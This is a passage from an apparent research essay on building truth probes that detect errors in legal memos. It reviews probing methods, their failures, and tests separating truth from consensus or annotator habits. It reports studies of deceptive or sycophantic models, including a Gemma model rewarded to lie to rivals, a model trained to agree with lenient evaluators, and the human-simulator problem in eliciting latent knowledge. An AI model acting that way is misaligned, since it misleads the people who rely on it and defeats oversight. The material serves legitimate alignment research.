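For example, suppose the activations contained only two numbers. The first is +1 if a sentence is true and −1 if it is false. The second is +1 if lawyers generally accept the sentence and −1 if they don't. Of 100 sentences, 50 are true and accepted, 40 are false and rejected, and 10 are false but accepted. The sentence about void judgments is false but accepted, so its activations are (−1, +1).

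with correct labels: θ = (1, 1) − (−1, −0.6) = (2, 1.6), and the sentence scores −2 + 1.6 = −0.4

with consensus labels: θ = (0.67, 1) − (−1, −1) = (1.67, 2), and the sentence scores −1.67 + 2 = 0.33

A negative score means "error", so ten labels out of 100 decide whether the probe catches the mistake.

### Training only on settled questions

A builder could leave out those ten sentences and train on the other 90. In the example, θ would be (2, 2), and the sentence about void judgments would score zero. This approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, avoids the wrong labels, but every sentence the probe trains on is then either both true and accepted or neither.

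Marks and Tegmark had a similar problem with probability. In statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlated strongly with the probability the model assigned to the text (r = 0.85). In negated statements the correlation reversed (r = −0.63), because "France" is also the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". Training on both kinds of statement stops a probe from relying on probability alone. Someone building a legal probe could similarly add settled statements that most courts had gotten wrong, though there may not be many.

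Settled questions also tend to be simpler than disputed ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on statements of increasing difficulty, using models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. In the middle layers, probes trained on single facts about cities also worked on negated facts and on pairs of facts. They did much worse on statements that require counting, such as how many of five listed cities are in Germany. Even a probe trained on counting statements about two cities ranked a true statement about five cities above a false one only 57% of the time. A probe trained on five cities did so 82% of the time, so the activations contained the information. In arithmetic, probes trained on two-step sums scored below 65% on three-step ones.

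The choice of layer also mattered. In some early layers, a probe trained on plain facts classified new plain facts almost perfectly but got almost every negated fact backwards. Testing only on sentences like those in the training set would not have revealed this.

These results are discouraging for law, where a disputed conclusion usually depends on several steps. Probes can also fail on data from a new source, even when the task stays the same. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports that changes in linguistic register left the truth direction in medical questions largely intact, but that probes failed to transfer between two collections of exam questions.

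### Contrast-consistent search

Unsupervised elicitation tries to avoid relying on outside verdicts. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to avoid copying human mistakes, so they searched a model's activations for a pattern that behaves as truth should. Their method, contrast-consistent search, writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once "No". It records the activations for both versions and subtracts each group's average from the activations in that group, so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last.

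A linear probe then gives each version a probability of being true, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimizes the average over all questions of the sum of two terms:

consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by answering 0.5 every time, so the confidence term rewards it for pushing one of the two probabilities towards zero. For the question "Can a party challenge a void judgment at any time?", the loss treats possible verdicts as follows:

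| Verdict | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency | Confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaning towards "yes" | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Evenly unsure | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Neither answer is true | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both answers are acceptable | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Burns and colleagues compare the confidence term to the law of excluded middle, which holds that every statement is either true or false. The loss therefore favors Dworkin's view over Hart's before the probe is trained on any legal text. If no court has decided whether the toy car is a vehicle, Hart would want a probe to reject both answers, but doing so increases the loss, while a confident mistake adds nothing to it.

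The loss also stays the same if "true" and "false" swap places. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading was more accurate, which requires some labels, although they describe a way to avoid this in principle. A builder could choose between the two readings using a few sentences whose truth is settled.

The first results were promising for their time. Averaged over five models and ten datasets, contrast-consistent search was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. When the researchers put wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of contrast-consistent search held up.

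A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that the loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "court". If the probe outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't, both terms of the loss are zero for every question. Which property a probe learns must therefore depend on something other than the loss, such as how prominent each property is in the activations.

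Their experiments confirmed this. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews, and many of the probes learned to detect the added word instead of whether the review was positive. They then added the opinion of an invented expert called Alice, and the probes predicted her opinion. In another test, they described Alice's general attitude without stating her verdict on each item. Almost half the probes, which differed only in their random starting point, still learned her view on the affected items.

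*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposed grouping similar activations and normalizing each group separately to remove prominent distracting features. Later tests found little benefit.

### Internal coherence maximization

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a coherent set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization, scores a whole set of labels at once:

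score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

To measure mutual predictability, the method takes each example in turn, shows the model all the other labelled examples, and records the probability the model gives to the missing label. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Three labels with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give a sum of −0.43, while three with 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 give −1.56, so the labels in the first set are easier to predict from one another. Labels would also be easy to predict if they were all the same, so the overall score subtracts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same maths problem both being labelled true. The constant α sets the balance between predictability and contradictions.

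There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so the method builds one up gradually:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example and give it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
3. Resolve any contradictions this creates, changing earlier labels if necessary.
4. Keep the change if the score rises. If the score falls, keep it only occasionally, and less often as the search goes on.

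The builder can then train a detector on the resulting labels. Models trained this way matched models trained on the correct labels in judging maths solutions and in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging, but experts reject those misconceptions, and the model has presumably read their corrections. In the void-judgment dispute, by contrast, most of the expert writing contained the mistake.

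The method also outperformed training on crowdworkers' labels at judging which of two chatbot responses was more helpful and harmless. The test labels were majority votes among four people, so the result shows that the method better predicts majority opinion. Wen and colleagues then trained a reward model without human labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels.

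The method fails when the intended standard is not salient to the model. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The resulting labels were no more accurate than random guesses. A firm's private policy on flagging deadlines would be just as hard to elicit.

Legal questions are harder to handle when several standards are equally coherent. "Text comes before precedent" and "precedent comes before text" would each produce predictable labels with no contradictions. Mutual predictability would favour whichever standard's labels the model predicts more easily, and in 2025 that would probably have been the standard most courts followed. The rule that conflicting answers cannot both be true allows both to be false, unlike contrast-consistent search, but it rules out the German examiner's verdict that two opposite solutions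 are both defensible.

### When opinion is more prominent than truth

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests of unsupervised elicitation methods were too easy. In most of the datasets, truth was the most prominent feature, correct and incorrect items were equally common, and every question had an answer. They built datasets without these advantages.

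They compared several methods on Llama 3.1 models that had not been trained as assistants. The probing methods included contrast-consistent search and a simpler technique that takes the direction in which the "Yes" and "No" activations differ most. For easy-to-hard generalization, they trained a probe on statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They also prompted the model with examples that it had labelled itself over several rounds. This is a substitute for internal coherence maximization that needs less compute and had produced labels of similar accuracy. For comparison, they trained some probes on the correct labels.

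Their first test used the 8-billion-parameter model. Each method had to distinguish the correct solution to a school-level maths problem from an incorrect one. In one version, each prompt added that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. The professor's view therefore carried no information about which solution was correct, yet the accuracy of most methods fell by more than ten percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and question marks usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and changing the tense usually lowered it by less than two. The researchers suggest that the professor's answer had a larger effect because the model represents agreement with a person more prominently than punctuation or grammar.

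The next test used politicians' and commentators' statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each had one label for political leaning and another for factual correctness, and the two were uncorrelated. Every method followed political leaning when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing, but nearly all of them still followed it when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. The only exceptions were methods that combined many probes. Comments from news sites gave a similar result. When the prompt was about whether a comment was sexually explicit, all the methods except the self-labelled examples tracked toxicity at least as closely as explicitness.

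Unbalanced training data caused less trouble than expected. Contrast-consistent search did at least as well when trained only on incorrect maths solutions as when trained on a balanced set, but clearly worse when trained only on correct ones. The latter case is more relevant to a memo detector, since most sentences in a memo are correct.

For questions without an objective answer, the researchers mixed maths solutions with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. They used the 70-billion-parameter model and wanted extreme scores for the maths and middling scores for the politics. They measured this with:

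relative confidence = ½ Var(maths) / Var(all)

Var is the variance of a method's scores, and "all" is an equal mixture of the two kinds of item. The result is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution, and approaches 1 if the political scores cluster in the middle of the maths scores. Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method had a result below 0.6, even though some ranked correct maths solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. If the two sets have the same average, 0.6 means that the maths scores had 1.5 times the variance of the political ones. Contrast-consistent search had a low result partly because it sorted the items into maths and politics, so a low result does not always mean that a method is overconfident. But the method that used self-labelled examples ranked the maths solutions well and was still overconfident about the political claims.

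Combining several probes, or adding a few easy labels to an unsupervised method, sometimes helped with these problems, but neither was reliable. Newer systems might do better, since the models tested date from 2024 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and none of the methods retrained them. A builder working on disputed questions would have trouble finding out whether they do, because that requires correct labels.

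Legal and policy writing is full of the features that misled these methods. A memo cites courts and treatises, argues for a client and often takes a recognizable side in a wider dispute. An unsupervised probe might separate sentences by whether an authority supports them, or by whether they favour plaintiffs, and still give consistent, confident answers. Deleting the authorities would discard useful evidence, because a court's ruling shows what the law is and sometimes helps to make it, whereas the professor's view was pure noise by design. The probe should take account of court rulings without just repeating them, but none of these methods determines how much weight it should give them.

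### A third outcome

A builder who has labels for questions without an answer can do better. Canavan and colleagues trained one probe on correct maths labels and gave the normative claims a target of 0.5. As intended, the probe gave extreme scores for maths and middling ones for politics. But someone has to decide in advance which claims are normative, and the unsupervised methods did not have that information.

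A probe score of 0.5, like an evenly split vote, does not show what caused it. One possible cause, according to *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025), is that the probe is bad at telling true from false.

One probe was trained to assign probabilities to three outcomes: true, false and neither. An evenly balanced question could get 0.5, 0.5 and 0, while a question with no answer could get 0, 0 and 1. The method trains a separate classifier for each outcome and then combines their scores into the three probabilities. It uses every word instead of only the last one, because a statement becomes true or false at a particular point, such as "Latvia" in "The city of Riga is in Latvia". This could help with legal sentences in which the mistake is a phrase in the middle, such as "at any time".

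The researchers tested 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion parameters. They let ordinary two-outcome probes abstain when neither "true" nor "false" clearly fitted, but those probes still often confidently classified "neither" statements as true or false. The three-outcome probe did better and generalized better to other subjects. Its directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a statement can score low on both.

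This is evidence that models represent a third kind of statement, but it does not show that some legal statements are neither true nor false. The "neither" examples were statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate". Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad define "neither" as a lack of support in what the model has learned, which is a form of ignorance. A model's training data includes a great deal on both sides of a famous legal dispute, so its activations for a disputed legal claim may be nothing like those for a claim about an imaginary city.

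A legal version would need sentences about questions that experts agree have no right answer. But Hart would label the toy car "neither" before a ruling, while Dworkin would rarely use that label. Two lawyers could agree about all the arguments on a question and still disagree about whether it belongs in the third group. The safest examples are choices that a statute leaves to the judge, such as a prison term between three and five years. Training on those and applying the probe to disputed doctrine would be another case of easy-to-hard generalization, with the same risk that the two kinds of question look different in the activations.

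A related result suggests that mistakes about the third label may do limited damage elsewhere. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) relabelled fictional or invented statements as true, retrained probes for 21 models, and counted how many ordinary true statements the probes stopped recognizing. The probes typically lost below 2% of the true statements about cities, 4% about medicine and 8% about word definitions. When the researchers instead put invented statements into a prompt and asked the models directly, the models stopped accepting about half or more of the truths about cities and words that they had accepted before. Relabelling disputed legal statements could have a larger effect, because they resemble settled ones much more than imaginary cities resemble real ones. Dies and colleagues list disputed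 claims among the cases still to test.

### Errors that stated confidence misses

Probes are still useful because asking a model how sure it is can reveal very little. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models multi-step arithmetic problems and planted a wrong answer in an earlier step. They tested five set-ups with 3 to 8 billion parameters, including one that wrote out long reasoning. Linear probes ranked a context with a planted error above a clean one more than 98% of the time. The best of six measures based on the models' word probabilities did so 69% of the time.

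The models' written answers gave almost no sign that they might be wrong. None of the four standard models hedged on any of its 258 problems. When the researchers required a confidence score, the scores clustered at the top and bottom of the scale, and the models were wrong about equally often at both ends. The probe also detected types of mistake absent from its training data, ranking them correctly more than 91% of the time.

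But the same probe could not predict whether the model's final answer would be wrong. Its scores were between 47% and 53%, no better than chance. The probe had learned to detect bad values earlier in the problem, because those were what its labels marked, and models sometimes recovered from them.

Someone building a probe for legal memos could plant errors in them, as Verma did with citations, and get exact labels without needing lawyers to agree. The probe might catch a misquoted deadline or a case that does not exist, but it would not be trained to judge whether a conclusion follows from correctly quoted authorities, which is what most expert disputes are about.

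### How context moves the truth direction

A probe trained on isolated sentences may also behave differently on sentences in a memo. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), an early study, measured how a probe's verdict on a statement changed with the text placed before it. The probes generally responded to relevant information, but text that should have made no difference often changed the verdict too.

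Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how much background text changes the direction. For each statement, they subtracted a model's activations when it was about to give the false verdict from those when it was about to give the true one. They did this with and without background text, then calculated the angle between the two results. Their material included legislative bills and political fact-checks, and their four models had 3 to 12 billion parameters. The two directions were almost at right angles in the early layers and closest in the middle ones, but they never fully matched. Text that contradicted what a model had learned in training turned the direction further than text that agreed with it. In three of the four models, the angle for contradictory text and for political fact-checks grew again in the later layers.

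Instructions also affect the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues compared bare statements with the same statements after the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions with and without the question were almost at right angles. Adding the question also made probes trained on arithmetic work better on simple facts. A builder should therefore choose the layer and the prompt wording together, and train the probe on text in the same form as the text it will be used on.

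For a memo detector, that means including the surrounding paragraph. The builder could place each settled sentence in several contexts, one with no authorities, one with supporting authorities and one with opposing authorities. If the label stays the same throughout, training penalizes the probe for following whatever the paragraph cites. The same technique is risky for a disputed sentence, because a newly cited decision may be a good reason to change the verdict. The builder would have to decide whether it is, and lawyers who disagree about the sentence will often disagree about that too.

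## Finding out whether the detector tracks truth, consensus or its annotators

Builders normally test a detector on labelled sentences that it has not seen. Most of those sentences state settled law, so their labels would be the same whether they were based on truth or consensus. High accuracy on them therefore doesn't show which of the two the detector tracks.

Suppose a test set contains 1,000 sentences, and truth and consensus differ on 20 of them. One detector always gives the true verdict and another always gives the consensus verdict:

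| Detector | The standard used for marking | 980 sentences where the two agree | 20 sentences where they differ | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-tracker | Truth | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Consensus-tracker | Truth | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Truth-tracker | Consensus | 100% | 0% | 98% |
| Consensus-tracker | Consensus | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two detectors' overall scores are only two points apart, and a truth-tracker that made careless slips on 2% of sentences would score 98%, the same as the consensus-tracker. If the gold labels come from a majority of experts, the consensus-tracker gets the higher score. But on the 20 sentences where the consensus is wrong, a truth-tracker with a 2% slip rate would get 19 or 20 right, and the consensus-tracker would get none.

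Such sentences are separating items, whose label depends on whether it follows the truth, the consensus or a particular annotator's view. A real detector may follow a mixture of the three. A detector that guessed at random would get 15 or more of the 20 right about 2% of the time, so a set of 20 can reveal a strong tendency to follow one of them but not a slight one.

A yes-or-no label on one kind of sentence cannot separate all three standards, so the builder needs to test the detector on two kinds. The annotators are wrong about both, but most of the profession shares their mistake on the first kind and is right about the second. A detector that tracks truth classifies both kinds correctly, one that tracks consensus classifies only the second correctly, and one that tracks its annotators gets both wrong.

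### Predicting the evaluator

The imaginary diamond-guarding system from Christiano and colleagues shows how a model could come to track its evaluators' opinions. The system records details such as which object is at each position in the room, while a person thinks in broader categories, such as whether the diamond is in the vault or in a robber's bag. A direct translator finds the diamond among those details and converts its position into one of the person's categories. A human simulator ignores the details and gives the answer a person would infer from the video and the list of actions.

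A simulator of lawyers would read a sentence in a memo and predict what a typical lawyer would think of it. Language models get a lot of practice at something similar, because they learn by predicting what people write.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) turned the argument into theorems. In one example, a model learns from an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. Even if every label is right, the training data cannot determine whether the model learns to predict correctness or the engineer's verdict. The two differ on code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice.

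Their first theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn, such as lawyers' trust in a familiar maxim, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances must copy them. The second theorem covers evaluators who make no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If the training method doesn't favor any of the equally capable models, it may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

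That condition matters because real training methods favour some patterns over others. Harris and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks learn simple patterns first, and that strong models trained on a weaker model's labels correct some of its mistakes. A detector might therefore learn the truth if the truth is the simpler pattern. The second theorem doesn't rule this out; it shows that nobody can guarantee it from behaviour alone. For void judgments, though, "accept what courts keep repeating" is also a simple pattern, so a detector might learn that instead.

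Harris and colleagues also deliberately trained a model to simulate evaluators. The model judged whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was right, and was rewarded for agreeing with the user even when the user was wrong. Each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers later described a strict evaluator, the model's false-positive rate was 21.6%, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions. The rate rose when they described more lenient evaluators. The method failed in three of nine training runs, but in the other six the model learned to fit its verdicts to the evaluator.

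Friedl and colleagues also distinguish truthful answers, which match the world, from honest ones, which report the model's best guess. They prove that the two coincide when a model is capable enough and has enough information. A weaker model's honest answers can be wrong, and a probe that read its beliefs perfectly would reproduce those errors.

### A probe fitted where two labels coincide

*The Truth Was Never Gone*, a September 2026 paper, tested what happens when a builder fits a probe only on examples where two candidate labels agree. A prompt tells a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. The true bit and the answer the task prescribes are therefore always the same with allies and always different with rivals.

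The main experiment used a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned through rewards to lie to rivals every time. A probe trained only on conversations with allies almost always got the true bit backwards in conversations with rivals. At the final layer, it ranked a true 1 above a true 0 only 0.6% of the time, while a probe trained on both kinds of conversation did so 100% of the time on the same activations. The activations therefore still contained the true bit, although the first result alone might suggest that the model had stopped representing it.

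The prescribed answer to a rival is the opposite of the truth, so the first probe also detected the prescribed answer with 99.4% success. Its training labels would have been the same if the builder had set out to detect the prescribed answer instead.

The labels do not determine which of the two a probe tracks. In two other models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, probes trained only on allies ranked the true bits correctly 82% and 97% of the time. In another test, two probes classified new conversations with allies perfectly, but on the same set of conversations with rivals, one scored 8% and the other 98.6%. More testing on allies would not have revealed this difference.

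A probe's accuracy also depends on which layer it reads. The probes that failed at the final layer worked perfectly at some earlier layers. The paper cites a similar finding from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), that probes in the middle layers usually recover a model's latent knowledge. Trying several layers takes little compute, but the builder needs separating items to see which layer is best.

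The probe trained on both groups had about twice as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage. The prompt also stated the bit outright, so the probe may simply have detected a copy of it. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both groups still reached 100% in the deeper layers, but no model in that version learned to deceive rivals reliably, so the main result could not be repeated there.

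In the memo task, settled sentences correspond to the allies, and the sentence about void judgments to a rival. Adding correctly labeled sentences like it to the training data would favor a probe that tracks the law over one that tracks general opinion. The builder also needs more such sentences for testing, and has to know the right answer for every sentence in both sets.

### Where to find separating items

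The builder can plant errors, as Verma did with legal citations. To turn them into separating items, the builder would give the altered memos to several lawyers and keep only the errors that most of them missed. The true label is certain, but a lawyer who overlooked a changed page number would accept the correction at once. These items can therefore distinguish a detector that tracks truth from one that tracks hurried verdicts, but not from one that tracks considered opinion.

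A builder can also plant opinions, for example by adding "most courts agree" at random to settled sentences, both true and false. If the phrase changes the detector's verdicts, the detector is following claims of consensus, much as the probes tested by Canavan and colleagues followed a professor's random answer. This test needs no disputed sentences, but it won't reveal whether the detector follows a consensus that the model absorbed during training and the memo never mentions.

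Test cases can also come from expert errors that were later exposed, such as physician-written HealthBench criteria that appeared to contradict medical guidelines. Because the profession wrote those guidelines, such cases mostly test whether the detector follows an individual annotator or the profession. They also over-represent mistakes that are easy to check.

Reversals such as the one on void judgments come closest to the disputes a legal detector will face. But a final ruling can be mistaken, and if the question lay in what Hart called the fringe of a rule, where its wording doesn't settle the answer, the earlier consensus may not have been wrong when lawyers held it. A test set can also mislead if most of its reversals favour the text of a rule over precedent, because a detector that always favours text will then appear to track the truth.

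The history of science has many views that a whole field later abandoned, such as the theory that light travels through an invisible "aether". Testing a detector on these views measures whether its judgments match those of later experts rather than earlier ones, so the test still measures agreement with a consensus. A match is good evidence that the detector tracks truth if the later experts had better evidence, as physicists did about the aether. It is weaker evidence in law and policy, where opinion can change because different people hold office.

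A test made up entirely of overturned views has a further flaw, because a detector that flagged every widely accepted statement would get full marks. The builder should add accepted statements that someone challenged and a court upheld. With 20 of each, the four simplest kinds of detector would score:

| Detector | 20 overturned statements | 20 upheld statements |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks truth | 20 | 20 |
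| Tracks the earlier consensus | 0 | 20 |
| Flags whatever is widely accepted | 20 | 0 |
| Guesses at random | about 10 | about 10 |

### Outcomes that the model may remember

A reversed ruling is a poor test for a model that has already read about the reversal. *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how large this problem can be. Its benchmark, LePhilBench, includes 110 US Supreme Court cases in which the Court's opinion and a dissent give opposite answers to the same yes-or-no question.

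Ten models answered the question from a summary of the facts. Their answers matched the Court's 90.9% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 77% to 97%. Always giving the more common answer would have matched the Court only 57.3% of the time.

Even if the Court is usually right, this result more likely reflects the models' memory than their skill at working out the law. The decisions date from June 2025 or earlier and the models came out in 2026, so their training data very probably included the outcomes. Zheng and colleagues also describe the models as mostly recalling the Court's judgment.

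The justices' own votes support the same conclusion. Every case had at least one dissent, so a justice chosen at random would have sided with the majority at most eight times in nine (89%). The models sided with the majority slightly more often than that after reading only a summary. This evidence is not conclusive, because someone who is good at predicting majorities will side with them more often than an individual justice does. The summaries might also hint at the result, a problem that Medvedeva and McBride found in other datasets of court decisions.

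The researchers then asked the models to predict how a particular justice had answered. They withheld the name and gave a profile based on the justice's earlier opinions, which covered fourteen questions such as whether the justice puts text above purpose. Without a profile, accuracy is 50% by design. The model sees the same input for the author of the Court's opinion and for the author of the dissent, so it can be right about only one of them. With a profile, average accuracy rose to 61.7%:

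| Justice to predict | Without a profile | With a profile |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the Court's opinion | 90.9% | 82.9% |
| Author of the dissent | 9.1% | 40.6% |
| Both | 50.0% | 61.7% |

The models extracted useful information from the profiles, since profiles that only disrupted their answers would have left the total at 50%. Most of the gain remained when the researchers removed the question closest to party ideology, so the information was not only political. However, the models may have recognized some justices from their profiles, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate memory from reasoning.

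Even with a profile, the models gave the Court's answer for most of the dissenters. A remembered outcome can evidently outweigh much evidence about how a judge thinks. A builder should therefore test a detector on rulings issued after its language model's training data ends, and report that score separately. If a detector matched 91% of older rulings but only about 57% of newer ones, its success on the older ones would be weak evidence that it understands the law.

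### Falsehoods that people used to believe

Researchers can use abandoned views to test whether a truth probe responds to what somebody believes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) studied 15 characters, ten of them historical figures and five of them typical people of particular eras. For each character, they generated 120 statements that the character would probably have believed and 120 on the same topics that the character would probably have rejected. One of the statements Darwin would probably have believed was that the aether transmits light waves. All 240 statements are false by today's standards, so a probe that tracks truth should score both groups low, while a probe that tracks the character's opinions should separate them.

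The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B to play the characters. For comparison, they trained another version to have "emergent misalignment", in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly in general. They measured how far each kind of training moved false statements on a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also challenged the model after it made a false claim and recorded how often it defended the claim.

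| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning on 300 answers written in character | +0.05 | 14% |
| Character training on a description of the character's outlook, followed by self-descriptions in character | +0.124 | 62% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% |

The last row concerns different falsehoods. The shift of 0.28 is for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible, while the 56% covers a wider range of statements.

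Fine-tuning produced a convincing character, but the probe still scored the character's false beliefs much as it had before. Prompting alone also changed what the model said with little change in the activations. If the probe had only been predicting the model's next claim, its scores would have changed much more. But under every method of role-play, including prompting, the probe scored falsehoods the character would have believed as more true than those the character would have rejected.

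Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a separate probe to tell the believed falsehoods from the rejected ones. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth probe's (cosine −0.003), so moving activations along one direction would hardly change the other probe's score.

This shows that the truth probe was not actually an endorsement probe, but the evidence is weaker than it may seem. The model's activations have 8,192 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.01 of zero. Also, nothing in the endorsement probe's training would have made it track truth, because all its training statements were false.

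A more serious limit is that the truth probe was trained on 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's collection, where truth and today's consensus agree. The experiment can separate truth from what Darwin's contemporaries believed, but not from what educated people believe now, because a probe that tracked today's consensus would have produced the same results.

*Social Priors* (2026) suggests that such a probe can follow whatever a model has been trained to accept as true. The experiment used versions of Qwen3-32B, each trained to treat one of four invented "worlds" as true and the other three as false. A probe trained beforehand on facts about cities and translations then scored claims about those worlds. In all 12 cases that could be tested, negating a claim lowered its score if the claim came from the version's own world and raised it if the claim came from another.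 Knowing what a model has learned to accept is useful for studying the model, but it does not show that the accepted claims are true.

Someone building a legal error detector could run a closer test with a language model whose training data ends before January 2026. They would fit a probe on the law that was settled at that time, then apply it to "at any time" and other accepted statements that courts later rejected. If the probe flagged these more often than similar statements that courts later upheld, it would be tracking something beyond the consensus at the time.

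The builder should keep the probe fixed when comparing versions of a model, or at least report results with and without refitting. After character training, a refitted probe gave lower scores to modern truths that the character would have rejected, but the original probe did not. *The Truth Was Never Gone* describes the same problem. Its probes scored from 8% to 100% when refitted for each of 14 prompts, while a single fixed probe never scored below 87.5%.

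### Testing for annotators' habits

A detector may also have learned the habits of the people who labelled its training data. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) presents three tests for this on datasets of language questions: whether a model became more accurate when its input included the annotator's identity, whether a model could identify the annotator from the example, and whether accuracy fell on examples from annotators absent from the training data.

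| Dataset | Annotators | Accuracy without the annotator's identity | Accuracy with it | Largest average drop for a group of new annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 52.2% | 56.4% | 23 points |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 53.6% | 55.3% | 10 points |
| MNLI | 380 | 82.9% | 84.5% | 5 points |

The gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance, and accuracy on that dataset and MNLI did not drop for some groups of new annotators. On OpenBookQA, accuracy fell for all five groups. One OpenBookQA annotator had written 24% of the examples, and a model could recognize that person's work quite reliably.

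Lower accuracy on a new annotator might only mean that this person writes harder questions. To check, Geva and colleagues moved 10–30% of a held-out annotator's examples into the training set. If the questions were just harder, adding these examples should have made little difference. On OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, accuracy on the remaining examples rose quickly, by 10–20 points, so the model had not previously learned that person's habits. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

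These annotators wrote the questions as well as the answers, so a model could recognize their phrasing. Lawyers who only label sentences give a model less to recognize, so the tests need some adjustment. The builder should assign memos to lawyers at random, then check whether knowing who labelled a sentence helps to predict its label. A second model could try to identify the lawyer from the sentence, the label and the written reason. If the second model succeeds mainly because one lawyer flags every unqualified deadline, those flags reflect that lawyer's habit.

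The builder can test the detector itself by training it on four lawyers' labels and comparing its output with a fifth lawyer's labels. All five should label the same test sentences, so that differences in difficulty don't affect the comparison. Suppose the detector agrees with the four lawyers 88% of the time and with the fifth 79% of the time. The detector may have learned the four lawyers' habits, or the fifth lawyer may be unusual. If the four lawyers also agree with the fifth only 79% of the time, the detector matches an outsider's labels as well as they do. The builder should then repeat the test, leaving out each lawyer in turn.

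Later work on annotator disagreement regularly uses such splits. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) includes a test in which each annotator appears in only one of the training, validation and test sets. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) compares performance on annotators seen in training with performance on new ones.

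Other work tries to predict annotators' habits instead of removing them. The survey *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes models that treat disagreement as systematic behaviour rather than noise around a hidden true label. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) trains a separate set of add-on weights for each annotator to reproduce that person's labels and explanations. A builder could use this approach to check for individual habits. If a model of one lawyer predicts that lawyer's new labels better than the shared detector does, the lawyer has a stable habit that colleagues do not share.

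All of these tests can miss a habit the whole panel shares. If the five lawyers come from the same New York practice, leaving one out will not reveal habits they all learned there, so the builder should also hold out whole firms, regions or schools of interpretation. Even a detector that agreed equally well with lawyers everywhere might have learned only the profession's consensus.

### What errors on disputed items reveal

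Builders may hope to learn what a detector tracks from where it makes mistakes. *Where Experts Disagree, Models Fail*, a study of implicit legal citations in French, reports that its models' errors cluster on disputed items. Its best system, which combined four language models, reached 77% accuracy and produced 66 false positives, or pairs it accepted although the gold label was negative. The first two readers had disagreed on 45 of these (68%), although such disputed pairs make up only a third of the dataset.

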